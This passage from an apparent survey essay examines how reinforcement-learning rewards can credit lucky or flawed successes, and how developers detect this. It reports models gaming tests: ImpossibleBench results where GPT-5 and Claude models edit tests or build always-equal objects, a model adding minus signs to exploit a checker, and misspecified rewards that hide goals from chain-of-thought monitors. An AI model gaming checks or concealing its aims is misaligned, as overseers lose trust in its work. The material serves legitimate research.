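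Sensitivity can also apply to a policy's answers. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) counts a response as a hack if it earns reward only because of a loophole. When the loophole is a hint in the prompt that gives away the answer, the test is to supply a wrong hint and see whether the model fails. The equivalent in the maze is to move the goal and rewrite the directions to match. A policy that follows directions goes to the new goal, but one that has memorized the old route does not. A stored route can't pass or fail this test by itself because it is only a list of moves.

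Sensitivity is hard to apply in mathematics, because no one can make sense of a case in which 16/64 is not 1/4. Duncan Pritchard's safety condition, from *Epistemic Luck* (2005), avoids this problem. A belief is safe if, in nearly all similar situations where the person forms a belief in the same way, the resulting belief is true, even if it is a different belief. A model that reduces 16/64 by cancelling the sixes would also reduce 26/63 to 2/3, which is wrong, so its correct answer was unsafe. The gold program is also unsafe, because two more silvers for China would make it fail. The habit of reordering moves in the maze is unsafe because traps cover 14 of the 49 squares.

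A method can be safe without being competent. Pritchard later gave the example of a man who reads the temperature from a broken thermometer while a hidden helper adjusts the heating to match the reading. The man's beliefs are always true, but he has no ability to tell the temperature. The agent that visited coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert is much like him while the expert is there.

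In *A Virtue Epistemology* (2007), Ernest Sosa calls an archer's shot accurate if it hits the target, adroit if it shows skill, and apt if it hits because of that skill. If one gust of wind blows a skilful shot off course and another blows it back, the shot is accurate and adroit but not apt. The gold program is accurate but not adroit, because it never looks at the silver column. A derivation that uses a competent method but reaches the right answer only because two sign errors cancel is adroit but not apt. Neither the program nor the derivation would earn a reward based on aptness.

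This last verdict looks wrong as a guide to training, because competence explains who deserves credit for a success, not what will happen if the success is repeated. Nearly every step of the derivation with two sign errors is good, and making those steps more common would probably help. Wen and colleagues similarly found that flawed chains from late in training were useful for fine-tuning. Imitating sound work can also do harm. The code in Azarbal and colleagues' training answers was sound, but imitating the answers made GPT-4o-mini worse.

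Someone who favours competence can answer by judging each step separately, so that the steps around the sign errors earn reward and the thoughts about satisfying a faulty test do not. This is a reasonable fix, but it assumes that the written steps show how the model reached its answer.

Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, found that a language model's actions can succeed when its explanation is wrong, and vice versa. He had models optimize the settings of compilers, the programs that translate code into machine instructions, and explain their choices. The models could observe little of what determined the speed of the compiled code, and their actions succeeded more often than their explanations did, by 31 percentage points. When they tuned the training settings of machine-learning models, where they could observe much more, their explanations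 were right more often than their actions worked, by 30 points. The explanations were coherent in both cases. The study compared only two kinds of task, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference between them runs from 33 to 91 points. But if a model can act well and explain badly, a flawed explanation is weak evidence that the action succeeded by luck.

Under the competence view, someone must also decide which situations count as similar. If every table the model will be given has the same leader in gold and silver, the gold program is safe by Pritchard's definition. Developers can settle this by specifying where they intend to use the model, but the same output may then count as competent for one use and lucky for another.

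### Judging by what the update strengthens

Another approach is to ask which tendencies the update strengthens, regardless of the output's merits. Alex Turner made an influential argument for thinking about rewards this way in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He objects to the common description of a trained agent as trying to maximize reward. In the kind of training he discusses, which includes the policy updates behind RLVR, the algorithm uses the reward to change the policy's parameters, and the policy need not represent the reward.

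In one of Turner's examples, people press a button to reward a robot whenever it puts trash in a can. Turner expects the robot to get better at recognizing and picking up trash, and sees no reason to expect it to start valuing the button. He also points out that a reward selects equally for everything that coincides with it. If the robot's goal is the only red object in training, rewarding the robot for reaching the goal also selects for reaching red things.

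The mathematics of the update makes this more precise. Suppose the policy π has parameters θ and gives output y to task x, with advantage A. With a step size η, the basic update is

Δθ = ηA ∇log π(y|x).

For a small step, the log-probability of another output y′ on another task x′ changes by about

ηA ∇log π(y′|x′) · ∇log π(y|x).

The product of the two gradients is positive if similar changes to the parameters would make both outputs more likely. Rewarding one answer therefore also raises the probability of answers that the network produces in a similar way, whether or not the rewarded answer was lucky.

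An invented policy with two habits shows how much can depend on one lucky success. One habit, with strength g, favours the gold column whatever the question. The other, with strength m, favours the column the question names. On a question about gold, both habits favour the gold column, so the policy picks it with probability 1/(1 + e^−(g + m)). On a question about silver, the habits conflict, so the probability of picking gold is 1/(1 + e^−(g − m)). Both strengths start at 0, so the policy initially picks each column half the time.

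Suppose the policy first picks gold on a gold question and gets an advantage of 1. With a step size of 1, both habits rise to 0.5, because the success gives no evidence about which habit caused it. The next rewarded output is on a silver question, and the table compares a sound success on that question with a lucky one.

| Rewarded output on the silver question | Strength of gold habit | Strength of matching habit | Right column on gold questions | Right column on silver questions |
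|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silver program | 0 | 1 | 73% | 73% |
| Gold program, by luck | 1 | 0 | 73% | 27% |

After the lucky success, the policy does as well as the other on gold questions but much worse on silver ones. In this example, the first success did some harm because the update strengthened the shortcut along with the right habit, even though the output was sound.

Turner regards the perfect-labels experiment as a success for his view, which led him to suggest that correct outputs could still teach a model the wrong thing. Some readers replied that researchers had long expected policies to earn high reward for the wrong reasons. Another reader distinguished two claims. An update clearly makes the written reasoning more likely, because that reasoning is part of the output. But it does not necessarily strengthen the internal computation that produced the text, since a different computation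 may be the easiest way to make the same words more likely. Turner had already corrected his essay on a similar point in November 2022, when he withdrew the claim that reward in general reinforces the computations that preceded it. The experiment fits the claim about written reasoning but provides little evidence on whether updates strengthen the computation behind it.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, raised a more basic objection in the comments on the essay. If a policy understands the world well, choosing actions because they will lead to reward should work better than trying to complete the task. Training should then favour reward-seeking over time, whatever habits the early successes strengthened. Steven Byrnes replied that training may never reach that point. If reward and task completion agree in the first cases, the policy may come to favour task completion and then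 avoid the actions that would change this. Lukas Finnveden found this reply less convincing where the reward is slightly wrong almost everywhere. When people rate a policy's answers, for example, the policy can nearly always get a slightly higher rating by working out what the raters will like.

Finnveden's distinction matters for accidental matches. If the gold leader also leads in silver on every training table, the gold and silver programs earn the same reward, and which one the policy uses may depend on the habits that early updates strengthen. If a reward model gives a small bonus for length on every answer, every batch pushes the policy toward longer answers, so an early habit of writing short ones is unlikely to last.

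It may still be hard to know which tendency an update has strengthened. Developers can observe behaviour on altered tasks, which brings back much of the outcome view, or they can look inside the network. Mini and colleagues (2023) later studied a network trained to find a goal in mazes. They found that it pursued several goals depending on the context, and that they could partly redirect it by changing eleven internal channels that tracked the goal's location. That network was small, and its task was far simpler than writing code or mathematics.

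### Three separate questions

Judging the output, the update and the trained policy separately resolves much of the disagreement. An output is good if it has the intended property. An update is good if it makes the property more common, on the tasks where people will use the model, than it would be without that update. The policy is good if its outputs have the property often enough on those tasks. The table applies these criteria to cases already described.

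| Case | Output | Update | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold program on the original medal table | Right answer | Strengthens the gold habit | Fails where the two leaders differ, if the habit wins |
| Lucky routes in the maze | Reach the goal | Harmful compared with leaving them out | Succeeds in 70% of new mazes |
| Honest code with thoughts about tests, used to train GPT-4o-mini without the instruction | Correct code | Raises the rate of special cases | Worse than before |
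| The same code, used to train GPT-4.1 without the instruction | Correct code | Lowers the rate of special cases | Better than before |

The last two rows use identical outputs, so the value of an update can't depend on the output alone. GPT-4.1 already wrote special cases often, and the honest code may have helped it more than the accompanying thoughts harmed it. One reader suggested that GPT-4o-mini might also improve with much longer training, but Azarbal and colleagues did not report testing this.

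Whether an update is good can also depend on the stage of training and on how the policy will be used. Reinforcing a lucky success may help an early policy produce its first usable program, but may become an obstacle once the policy can find a sound program. A policy that succeeds in 70% of new mazes may be good enough for a game but far too unreliable for a robot among real hazards, although its training history is the same in both cases.

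If a policy has already learned from lucky successes, a developer might try to correct its choices afterwards without retraining it. Agarwal and colleagues tested this on WikiTableQuestions by training a separate function to re-rank the policy's candidate programs. A version that used only the auxiliary reward's features lowered accuracy by 3.0 points. A version that also used the policy's probabilities raised accuracy by 0.2 points, compared with 0.8 for MeRL, which changed the rewards during training. Re-ranking was harder because the function had to separate right programs from wrong ones as well as sound programs from lucky ones.

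## How accidental matches are detected

To detect accidental matches, developers can change a task's inputs, set tasks that no sound output can pass, or examine the reasoning behind an answer. The random-reward run described earlier helps show how much the policy learned from a reward, and the tests below help show what it learned.

### Rerunning an output on changed inputs

Pasupat and Liang paid crowd workers to answer each question on altered tables. *Weakly Supervised Semantic Parsing with Execution-based Spurious Program Filtering* (Lee, Kim and Jung, 2023) uses changed inputs without any new answers. One of its datasets contains statements such as "There is a blue square", usually with four pictures per statement and a label for whether the statement is true of each. A search collects programs that give the right verdict on all of a statement's pictures. The method then runs these programs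 on about 80 other pictures and treats their majority verdict on each picture as correct. A program's score is the share of pictures on which it agrees with the majority, and the method discards programs that score below a threshold.

Lee and colleagues labelled the programs for 30 statements by hand to see how well the filter worked.

| Threshold | Share of discarded programs that were spurious | Share of spurious programs discarded |
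|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 99.5% | 40.0% |
| 0.9 | 99.6% | 57.8% |
| 1.0 | 99.4% | 82.0% |

Even at the strictest setting, almost everything the filter discarded was spurious. But training worked best at a setting of 0.8, which left 60% of the spurious programs in place. At that setting, filtering raised the share of test statements the trained system got right on all four pictures from 74.0% to 75.2%. Lee and colleagues suspect that a strict filter discards too many correct programs early in training.

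The majority can also be wrong. For "There are 2 black blocks", a program that checked for at least two black objects got a perfect score, while the correct program, which checked for exactly two, scored 0.62. A vote could fail on the medal question in the same way, because the gold and best-rank programs give the same answer on tables ranked by gold and would outvote the silver program.

A vote is unnecessary when the correct answers after a change are already known. Helff and colleagues renamed the trains in their logic puzzles but kept each train's cars and direction, so they knew the correct answers in advance. Their test checks the same output with the old names and with the new ones, and counts it as a shortcut if it passes only with the old names. The test needs only the output, so it also works on commercial models whose parameters and reasoning are hidden.

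The shortcuts were concentrated in the hard puzzles, with 40 in the ten easiest levels and 458 in the ten hardest. GPT-5-mini produced none at its low reasoning setting, 32 at medium and 84 at high. Some shortcuts looked like general rules. In one puzzle, GPT-5 defined an eastbound train as one that has any of several cars, each identified by name, but this definition fails if the cars are renamed.

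Renaming can expose only shortcuts that use names. Suppose a rule lists a description of every eastbound train in the puzzle, such as one with a short red car and a long blue one, or one with three green cars. The rule passes on both the original and renamed puzzles because renaming doesn't change colours or lengths. The checker would need to test the rule on new trains to detect that it is only a list.

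Renaming should also leave the correct verdict unchanged, but a test made only of such changes can miss accidental matches. A program that always returned "USA" would pass every one of them on the original medal table. A test therefore also needs changes that alter the correct answer, such as giving China extra silver medals, or that remove the evidence for it. *Uncovering Shortcut Amplification in Video RLVR* (2026) removes evidence to test models that answer questions about videos. It replaces frames, masks regions or disrupts the video's timing while keeping the question and the response so far the same, then measures how much the model's predictions change. If they hardly change, the model is probably relying on the wording instead of the video. If they do change, the model used something in the video, but that could be a caption or a watermark instead of the event in question.

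### Impossible tasks

A developer can also make the reward conflict with the property. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changes the tests in coding tasks so that no program that follows the written description can pass. A model that passes must have violated the description, so developers can detect the violation without reading its code.

They had Claude Sonnet 4 make two kinds of change to the tests. A one-off change alters a single expected result, such as requiring f(2) to equal 5 when the description implies 4. A conflicting change keeps the original test and adds the altered one, so f(2) would have to equal both 4 and 5. To check the altered SWE-bench tasks, they ran the new tests on the developers' own fix and on an empty patch, both of which should fail. They discarded 8.8% of the one-off versions and 3.4% of the conflicting ones because the fix or the empty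 patch passed. The final collection has 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 103 shorter problems from another benchmark, LiveCodeBench, each in both versions.

The models could read and edit the tests and submit more than once. They had instructions not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if a test contradicted the description. GPT-5 still passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, though only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50% and o3 49%.

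The Claude models mostly edited the tests, while OpenAI's models used a wider range of methods. In one task, GPT-5 created an object type that counted as equal to any string, so one value could match two different expected strings. Claude Sonnet 3.7 once added a counter that made a function return a different result on its second call.

The rates depend heavily on the instructions and on whether the model has another way to end the task.

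| Change in conditions | Conflicting tasks from | GPT-5's pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Strict instructions in place of loose ones | LiveCodeBench | 92% → 1% |
| Strict instructions in place of loose ones | SWE-bench | 66% → 54% |
| An option to stop and call for a person | SWE-bench | 54% → 9% |

The option to stop had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests brought pass rates close to zero, but the models also solved fewer of the ordinary tasks.

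A model with a low pass rate on impossible tasks can still pass ordinary tasks with faulty code. The faulty seaborn patch described earlier passed a weak test without any trick, and a model that wrote only such patches could still score 0% on ImpossibleBench, the best possible score.

Passing an altered test also proves that a solution violates the description only if the description specifies the result that was changed. If a one-off change alters a detail that the issue never mentioned, as in the overly strict tests that OpenAI found, the new test may require something that the description equally allows. Running the developers' fix can't rule this out, because that fix follows their original choice and will fail the altered test whether or not the description allows the new result.

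Since the passing attempts are known violations, Zhong and colleagues also used them to test model judges that read the full record of an attempt. Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 caught 86% to 89% of the violations on LiveCodeBench tasks. On SWE-bench tasks, Sonnet 4 caught 42% to 50% and Opus 4 caught 57% to 65%. In one missed case, the task was to replace two outdated option names in Django, a web framework, and the altered test required the outdated name to take priority if both it and its replacement were present. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote code that did this and justified it as backward compatibility, and the judge accepted the explanation.

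Developers can test a reward signal in a similar way by scoring outputs that they know lack the intended property, such as those of the do-nothing agent.

### The errors of a strict judge

Mang and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge whether the reasoning behind correct answers was sound. They compared its verdicts with human labels on 859 solutions.

| | Judge: sound | Judge: flawed | Total |
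|---|---|---|---|
| Humans: sound | 462 | 93 | 555 |
| Humans: flawed | 9 | 295 | 304 |
| Total | 471 | 388 | 859 |

The judge flagged 295 of the 304 flawed solutions, a recall of 97%. But it flagged 388 solutions in all, and the humans agreed with only 76% of those flags (its precision). A developer who relied on the judge alone would estimate that 45% of the solutions were flawed, while the humans found that 35% were.

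When the judge tested by Mang and colleagues labeled a solution flawed, it was wrong almost a quarter of the time. They conclude that it wrongly labels very few solutions as flawed, but the figures they report, a precision of 98.1% and a recall of 83.2%, measure how well it identifies sound solutions.

The errors look different on each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Flawed, according to the judge | Flawed, according to humans | Precision of the judge's flags | Share of sound solutions flagged |
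|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 30% | 14% | 47% | 18% |
| AIME 2024 | 51% | 41% | 78% | 19% |
| AMC 2023 | 52% | 45% | 86% | 13% |
| OlympiadBench | 58% | 53% | 87% | 16% |

On MATH500, more than half of the judge's flags were wrong, although it was about as strict there as elsewhere, because there were many more sound solutions to flag by mistake. Similarly, if a policy improves during training and flawed solutions become rarer, a larger share of the judge's flags will be wrong even though the judge hasn't changed.

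A small set of human labels can correct the estimate. Let r be the share of flawed solutions that the judge flags, and f the share of sound ones that it flags. If a fraction x of the solutions is flawed, the judge flags a fraction F = rx + f(1 − x), so

x = (F − f)/(r − f).

The MATH500 results can be used to test this method. On the other three benchmarks combined, r is 96.5% and f is 15.2%. The judge flagged 29.7% of the MATH500 solutions, so the estimate is (0.297 − 0.152)/(0.965 − 0.152), or about 18%. This is much closer to the human figure of 14% than the judge's raw 30%, but it is still too high because the judge was a little stricter on MATH500 than on the other benchmarks combined.

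Labeling a sample of the solutions being studied is safer. Suppose the judge has read many thousands of solutions and flagged 45.2% of them, and people then check 100 flagged and 100 unflagged solutions picked at random. If 76 of the flagged ones and 2 of the unflagged ones are flawed, the estimated share of flawed solutions is 0.452 × 0.76 + 0.548 × 0.02, or about 35%, with a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. Checking 200 random solutions without using the judge would give a margin of nearly 7 points.

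The judge accepted 9 of the 304 flawed solutions, or 3%, but even rare errors matter for measures such as Verified Pass@1024, which need only one accepted solution per question. If a model reaches the right answer to a question 100 times, always by flawed reasoning, the judge has a 95% chance of accepting at least one of the solutions, assuming its errors are independent. These errors probably don't explain the rubric-trained model's lead on that measure, because eight of the nine flawed solutions the judge accepted came from the model trained on answers.

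Smaller judges were much less reliable. Mang and colleagues compared three of them by F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. The rubric model scored 0.69, Qwen3-4B scored 0.55 with a prompt that listed the six kinds of flaw, and a reward model that scores individual steps scored 0.38. Gemini's F1 score for flawed solutions in the first table above is 0.85, though the smaller judges may have read different solutions.

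### Whether the answer depends on the reasoning

A judge that reads a chain of reasoning can check whether the reasoning supports the answer, but not whether it produced the answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) introduces two measures to study this in models trained with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

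The first, causal importance of reasoning (CIR), cuts the reasoning short and checks whether the model would still give the same answer. Let p_T be the probability of the model's answer after all T tokens of its reasoning, and p_k the probability of that answer after only the first k tokens. The measure is

CIR = (1/T) Σ JS(p_k, p_T), summed over k from 1 to T.

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 if the two probabilities are equal and at most about 0.69 with natural logarithms. Suppose an answer's final probability is 0.9. If its probability was already 0.85 throughout the reasoning, CIR is about 0.003, and the reasoning made almost no difference. If its probability was 0.1 for the first nine tenths of the reasoning and then jumped to 0.9, CIR is about 0.33.

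The second measure, sufficiency of reasoning (SR), tests whether a reader could work out the answer from the reasoning alone. Yu and colleagues removed the answer from the text and gave the rest to GPT-4o-mini, once with the question and once without it. SR is 1 if GPT-4o-mini gave the same answer both times and 0 otherwise.

Researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 kinds of task from the ReasoningGym collection, with a reward that depended only on the final answer. CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and ended below 0.1 on 18. SR fell on 17. Tasks that started with low scores rarely improved, and both measures rose reliably only where accuracy rose by more than 50 percentage points.

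In a geometry task, the trained model wrote out slopes, line equations and the point where the lines met, and both measures rose. In a task that applied a series of operations to a grid of numbers, the reasoning shrank to a general plan without intermediate grids, even though accuracy could still improve.

Yu and colleagues suspected that the model didn't need reasoning for some of these tasks, so they also trained copies to answer immediately. On tasks where CIR and SR had both ended below 0.15, the copies did about as well as the reasoning models, averaging 5 points higher. Where either measure had ended high, the reasoning models were 18 points ahead. A model with a low score may therefore have learned to do the task properly without writing out the steps, so the score alone doesn't prove that it took a shortcut. Even then, a reward for sound reasoning would be scoring text that had little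 to do with the answer.

Fine-tuning on a few worked examples before RLVR raised both CIR and SR. Yu and colleagues chose eight tasks on which both had been close to zero, and had o3-mini write reasoning for them as if teaching a student. They fine-tuned the starting model on this reasoning without the final answers, then trained it with the ordinary reward. The table gives approximate scores at the end of training.

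| Worked examples | CIR | SR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Final accuracy also rose, from about 30% without the examples to between 50% and 63% with the larger sets.

Yu and colleagues also added either CIR or SR to the reward for each rollout, which requires no worked examples. Rewarding one measure generally raised the other too, and accuracy stayed about the same as with the ordinary reward. A policy could raise its SR by copying the question into its reasoning, so they measured SR again after removing paraphrases of the question and still found an improvement. The added reward did not reliably raise accuracy on tasks that the starting model almost never solved.

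Neither measure tests whether the reasoning is valid. A model that reduces 16/64 by cancelling the sixes could score well on both, because its answer depends on that step and a reader could follow the step to the same answer. SR also checks only whether GPT-4o-mini's two answers match, so the same wrong answer twice counts as a success. The models had at most 7 billion parameters and most of the tasks were puzzles, so larger models on harder problems may depend more on their reasoning.

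### How early the reward is available

*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* uses a procedure called TRACE to look for reward hacking. TRACE cuts a model's reasoning off at several points, makes the model answer at each one, and plots the average reward against the share of the reasoning used. The score is the area under this curve. TRACE assumes that exploiting a loophole takes less work than solving the task, so a model that exploits one should be able to earn the reward early, which would raise its score.

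Suppose a model has to answer after 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of its reasoning. If it solves the problem, the average rewards might be 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1, which gives an area under the reward curve of 0.34. If it uses a leaked answer, they might be 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 1 and 1, for an area of 0.94. TRACE uses this area as the response's score and flags the response if the score is above the average for the policy before training.

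The researchers planted loopholes in mathematics and coding tasks and trained models to exploit them. Some mathematics prompts contained the correct answer, disguised as a problem number. In other runs, the checker accepted any negative number as correct. Asked how many ways seven books could be arranged under certain rules, one model worked out 115,200 and put a minus sign in front of its final answer. Its reasoning gave no hint of the trick, but models with this habit already gave negative answers when they were forced to stop reasoning early and answer.

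When mathematics answers were leaked, TRACE reached an F1 score of nearly 1.0, while a much larger model that read the reasoning scored about 0.7. When code solutions were leaked, TRACE scored 0.6 and the model that read the reasoning scored below 0.1. The researchers also identified the planted loopholes without labels by grouping problems by TRACE score and comparing the text in each group.

TRACE can miss a lucky success that comes only after long reasoning. In the geometry problem from Mang and colleagues' study, the model reached the correct point only at the end of its faulty derivation, so its curve might look like that of a sound solution. TRACE may also raise false alarms if training makes a policy skilled enough to solve problems early in its reasoning, although the scores of models trained without loopholes stayed flat in these experiments. TRACE also needs written reasoning to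 cut short. One small model trained with a coding loophole stopped writing any reasoning, so neither method could evaluate it.

### When the reasoning doesn't reveal the goal

A flawed reward can also train a model to produce outputs that its written reasoning doesn't reveal. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) trained pairs of models from the same starting point on the same prompts. One model in each pair was trained with a reward that matched the purpose of the task, and the other with a reward that favoured something else.

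| Task | Reward that matched the purpose | Misspecified reward |
|---|---|---|
| Write a response | Stay within a word limit | Exceed the limit |
| Score two responses that people liked equally | Give equal scores | Prefer Gemini's response to Claude's |
| Write code | Pass all the tests | Pass some tests but not all |

The experiments used three starting models with 20 to 120 billion parameters. At the end of training, 87% of outputs from the models trained on misspecified rewards were violations, compared with 5% from the control models. A monitor, GPT-5.6 Luna, received the purpose, the prompt and the reasoning, but not the output, and flagged only 18% of the violations.

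On the length task, the models reasoned mainly about staying within the limit, then wrote responses that were sometimes three times that long. In some coding runs, the reasoning shrank to phrases such as "Output code". GPT-4.1 mini, a weaker monitor, did worse than the stronger monitor on these two tasks. On the scoring task, both did about equally badly because the reasoning rarely mentioned which company's model had written a response, and a better monitor can't recover information that the reasoning doesn't contain.

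These rewards contradicted the prompts, which is more extreme than most accidental matches. To test whether the contradiction caused the monitor's failures, Yan and Hewitt repeated the length task without stating a limit in the prompt. The monitor did slightly worse on average, although it did better for one of the three models, so a flawed reward can go undetected even when it doesn't contradict the prompt.

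Yan and Hewitt also found a partial remedy. A language model examined outputs from the first training run and their rewards, then wrote several descriptions of what the reward seemed to favour. They kept the description that most increased the starting model's reward when added to its prompts. They then repeated the training with this description in half of the prompts, but updated the policy as if the description were absent, so that the policy would learn to state the goal itself. For the scoring task, the language model correctly wrote in one description that the reward favoured Gemini's response regardless of quality.

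After this training, the monitor's detection rate rose from 18% to 85%. False alarms also increased, especially on the scoring task. The control models' description for that task called for scores as close to a tie as possible, regardless of quality, and the monitor mistook reasoning based on that description for a sign of a misspecified reward.

This remedy relies on the rewards in the training record, so it can't identify the right description if a shortcut earned the same rewards throughout.

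### Properties that no available judge can observe

For some properties, nobody can supply the correct answers or labels that these tests require. The effects of financial advice may take decades to appear, and reviewers may find an argument convincing because they can't recognize its error.

Suppose 30% of a model's programs contain a certain kind of bug, and reviewers notice it half the time. The rate estimated from their labels would be 15%, and collecting more labels would only make that wrong estimate more precise. An automatic judge compared with these labels would look accurate if it missed the same bugs and too strict if it caught them. The model might also learn which bugs the reviewers overlook, as in Friedl and colleagues' analysis of learnable mistakes.

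Human labels can be wrong, even in mathematics. Mang and colleagues' annotators may have missed flaws in some of the 93 solutions that only Gemini flagged. If so, Gemini's precision as a judge was higher than 76%.

Developers can plant bugs in correct programs and measure what fraction the reviewers find. But the bugs a policy learns to write may be harder to notice than the planted ones, particularly if training has rewarded it for programs that passed review.

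## Designing rewards that depend on the intended property

Many of these tests can become part of the reward. A developer can score the steps as well as the answer, require a proof that a program can check, or run each output on altered tasks. These changes make the reward depend more closely on the intended property, but each has drawbacks and adds a new signal that the policy may satisfy without having that property.

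### From answers to steps

In 2022, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared process and outcome rewards on school word problems. Both kinds of feedback produced similar numbers of right answers, but getting the steps right required process feedback or a reward model that imitated it. A year later, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI collected about 800,000 human judgements of single steps in solutions to harder problems. A reward model trained on these judgements picked out correct solutions more often than one trained on final answers. They used the reward models only to choose among finished solutions, so no policy could learn to exploit the models' errors.

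Human judgements of every step are expensive, and later projects mostly trained models to supply them.

### A penalty that changes sign

*FAPO* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a flawed solution that only a check of the steps would catch. Alice chooses a set of positive integers, and Bob lists every finite set of positive integers whose largest member is one of Alice's numbers. Bob's list has 2,024 sets, and the question asks for the sum of Alice's numbers. Her numbers are 4, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 and 11, which add up to 55. Qwen2.5-Math-7B miscounted Bob's sets and settled on the numbers from 1 to 10, which also add up to 55 but would give Bob only 1,023 sets.

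This paper is the source of the earlier estimate that 20% to 40% of correct rollouts are flawed positives. Ding and colleagues used another model, Qwen3-32B, to look for invalid steps in the correct rollouts of three models. When they then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a reward for the answer alone, accuracy rose steadily, but the flawed share of correct rollouts stayed near 30%. This is compatible with Wen and colleagues' theorem, because if accuracy doubles and 70% of correct rollouts remain sound, the sound share of all rollouts doubles too.

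Flawed positives were most common on problems a model rarely solved. When Ding and colleagues gave flawed positives the same reward as wrong answers, the policy improved more slowly at first but ended well ahead. They therefore looked for a reward that would encourage flawed positives early in training and discourage them later.

Their rule gives 1 for a sound solution, 0 for a flawed positive and −1 for a wrong answer. GRPO then scores each response relative to its group, so the other responses determine whether a flawed positive is reinforced or discouraged. In a group with two flawed positives and six wrong answers, the mean reward is −0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so a flawed positive gets an advantage of 0.75/0.43, or +1.73. The table compares this rule with two simpler ones.

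| Group of eight rollouts | Flawed positive's advantage, answer check alone | Same, if flawed counts as wrong | Same, under FAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 flawed, 6 wrong | +1.73 | 0 | +1.73 |
| 3 sound, 2 flawed, 3 wrong | +0.77 | −0.77 | 0 |
| 6 sound, 2 flawed | 0 | −1.73 | −1.73 |

FAPO reinforces a flawed positive when wrong answers outnumber sound ones in its group and discourages it when sound ones outnumber wrong ones. The first row suggests that counting flawed positives as wrong slowed early training because all eight rollouts then earn the same reward. In the last row, the answer check alone gives no signal, which is how Wen and colleagues' reproduction got stuck. FAPO would have kept correcting the flawed reasoning.

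FAPO's switch depends on the group, not on how long training has run, so flawed positives on the hardest tasks keep their full advantage. If a task stays so hard that a group contains one flawed positive and seven wrong answers, the flawed positive still gets an advantage of +2.65 at the end of training.

A harsher rule worked better in Ding and colleagues' tests. The 7B model scored 32.1 with the answer check alone, 34.6 when a flawed positive earned 1/3, 36.8 when it earned 0, and 39.6 when it earned −1/3. The penalty sizes printed in the paper for the first and last of these reward settings match the rewards given here but not the paper's formula. At −1/3, the switch comes once sound solutions number more than half the wrong answers, so flawed positives may help less early on than the standard rule implies.

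### An error-finder that must point to the error

Running Qwen3-32B on every rollout would have been too slow, so Ding and colleagues needed a smaller judge, but the available ones were too critical. On a test set of solutions with correct answers, Qwen3-4B-Instruct flagged 98% of the flawed positives, but only 69% of the solutions it flagged were flawed. They found that such judges gave too much weight to minor issues, such as an unsimplified fraction. Using such a judge in the reward would penalize sound solutions and train the policy to fix these minor issues.

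They trained the same small model on 85,000 solutions that reached the right answer, in which Qwen3-32B had marked the first error, if any. They kept a solution only if Qwen3-32B marked the same place all three times. Rewarding only the verdict would have brought back the original problem, because a judge can correctly call a solution flawed while objecting to a valid step. The reward therefore decreases as the step the judge names gets further from the step with the first error. For a ten-step solution whose first error is in step 3, naming step 3 earns 1, naming step 5 earns 0.8, naming step 9 earns 0.4, and calling the solution sound earns −1.

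After training, the small judge caught 91.4% of the flawed positives, and 87.5% of its flags were correct. Its teacher, Qwen3-32B, caught 90.8%, and 85.1% of its flags were correct.

The next table shows the results for a 32-billion-parameter policy. GPQA-Diamond is a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. The last two columns give the share of correct answers in which Qwen3-32B found a flaw.

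| Benchmark | Accuracy, answer check alone | Accuracy, FAPO | Flawed share, answer check alone | Flawed share, FAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 38.9% | 42.4% | 15.5% | 7.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 29.5% | 33.5% | 10.9% | 1.7% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 51.0% | 53.1% | 45.7% | 42.0% |

The policy also improved on programming problems, from 28.6% to 33.6%, although the error-finder was trained only on mathematics. On GPQA-Diamond the flawed share hardly changed, perhaps because guessing is easy with four options.

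Qwen3-32B both labelled the error-finder's training data and measured the share of flawed answers, so some of the decline may come from the policy avoiding the errors that this particular model notices. People checked 20 correct answers from each policy on each benchmark, and the number of flawed ones fell from 4 to 2, from 1 to 0 and from 10 to 7. These counts are consistent with Qwen3-32B's figures but are too small to rule this out.

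The error-finder added less than 20% to training time. Ding and colleagues also tried a more detailed reward, the proportion of steps that came before the first error the judge detected. The policy learned to write only the steps it was confident about. When it left out the difficult middle of a solution, the judge had no wrong step to find. After some early gains, progress stalled.

FAPO's simpler reward may have a milder fault of the same kind. The judge looks for the earliest error, so it may also flag a solution in which the policy makes a mistake and then corrects it. Under FAPO, responses became shorter as the policy relied less on self-correction. Ding and colleagues count this as a gain in efficiency, which it is on problems the policy can solve directly. But on harder problems, a policy that is less used to checking its work might do worse.

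### Rewards with a gate

A developer who grades both the answer and the reasoning has to combine the two grades into one reward. If the reward adds one point for a correct answer and one for sound reasoning, a correct answer reached through bad reasoning still earns a point. A gated reward gives credit for the answer only if the reasoning also passes.

*AUDITPLAN* (Jampani, Mishra and Ekbal, 2026) applies a gate to safety training, where refusing everything can look like good behaviour. The model first writes a short plan that users do not see. The plan labels the request as harmless, an attempt to obtain harmful content (a jailbreak) or an attempt to extract confidential instructions (leakage), and states whether the model will answer, refuse or deflect. To compute the reward, a program compares the label with the prompt's known category and the stated action with the model's response.

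| Plan | Safe answer | Unsafe answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +2 | −2 |
| Wrong | −0.5 | 0 |
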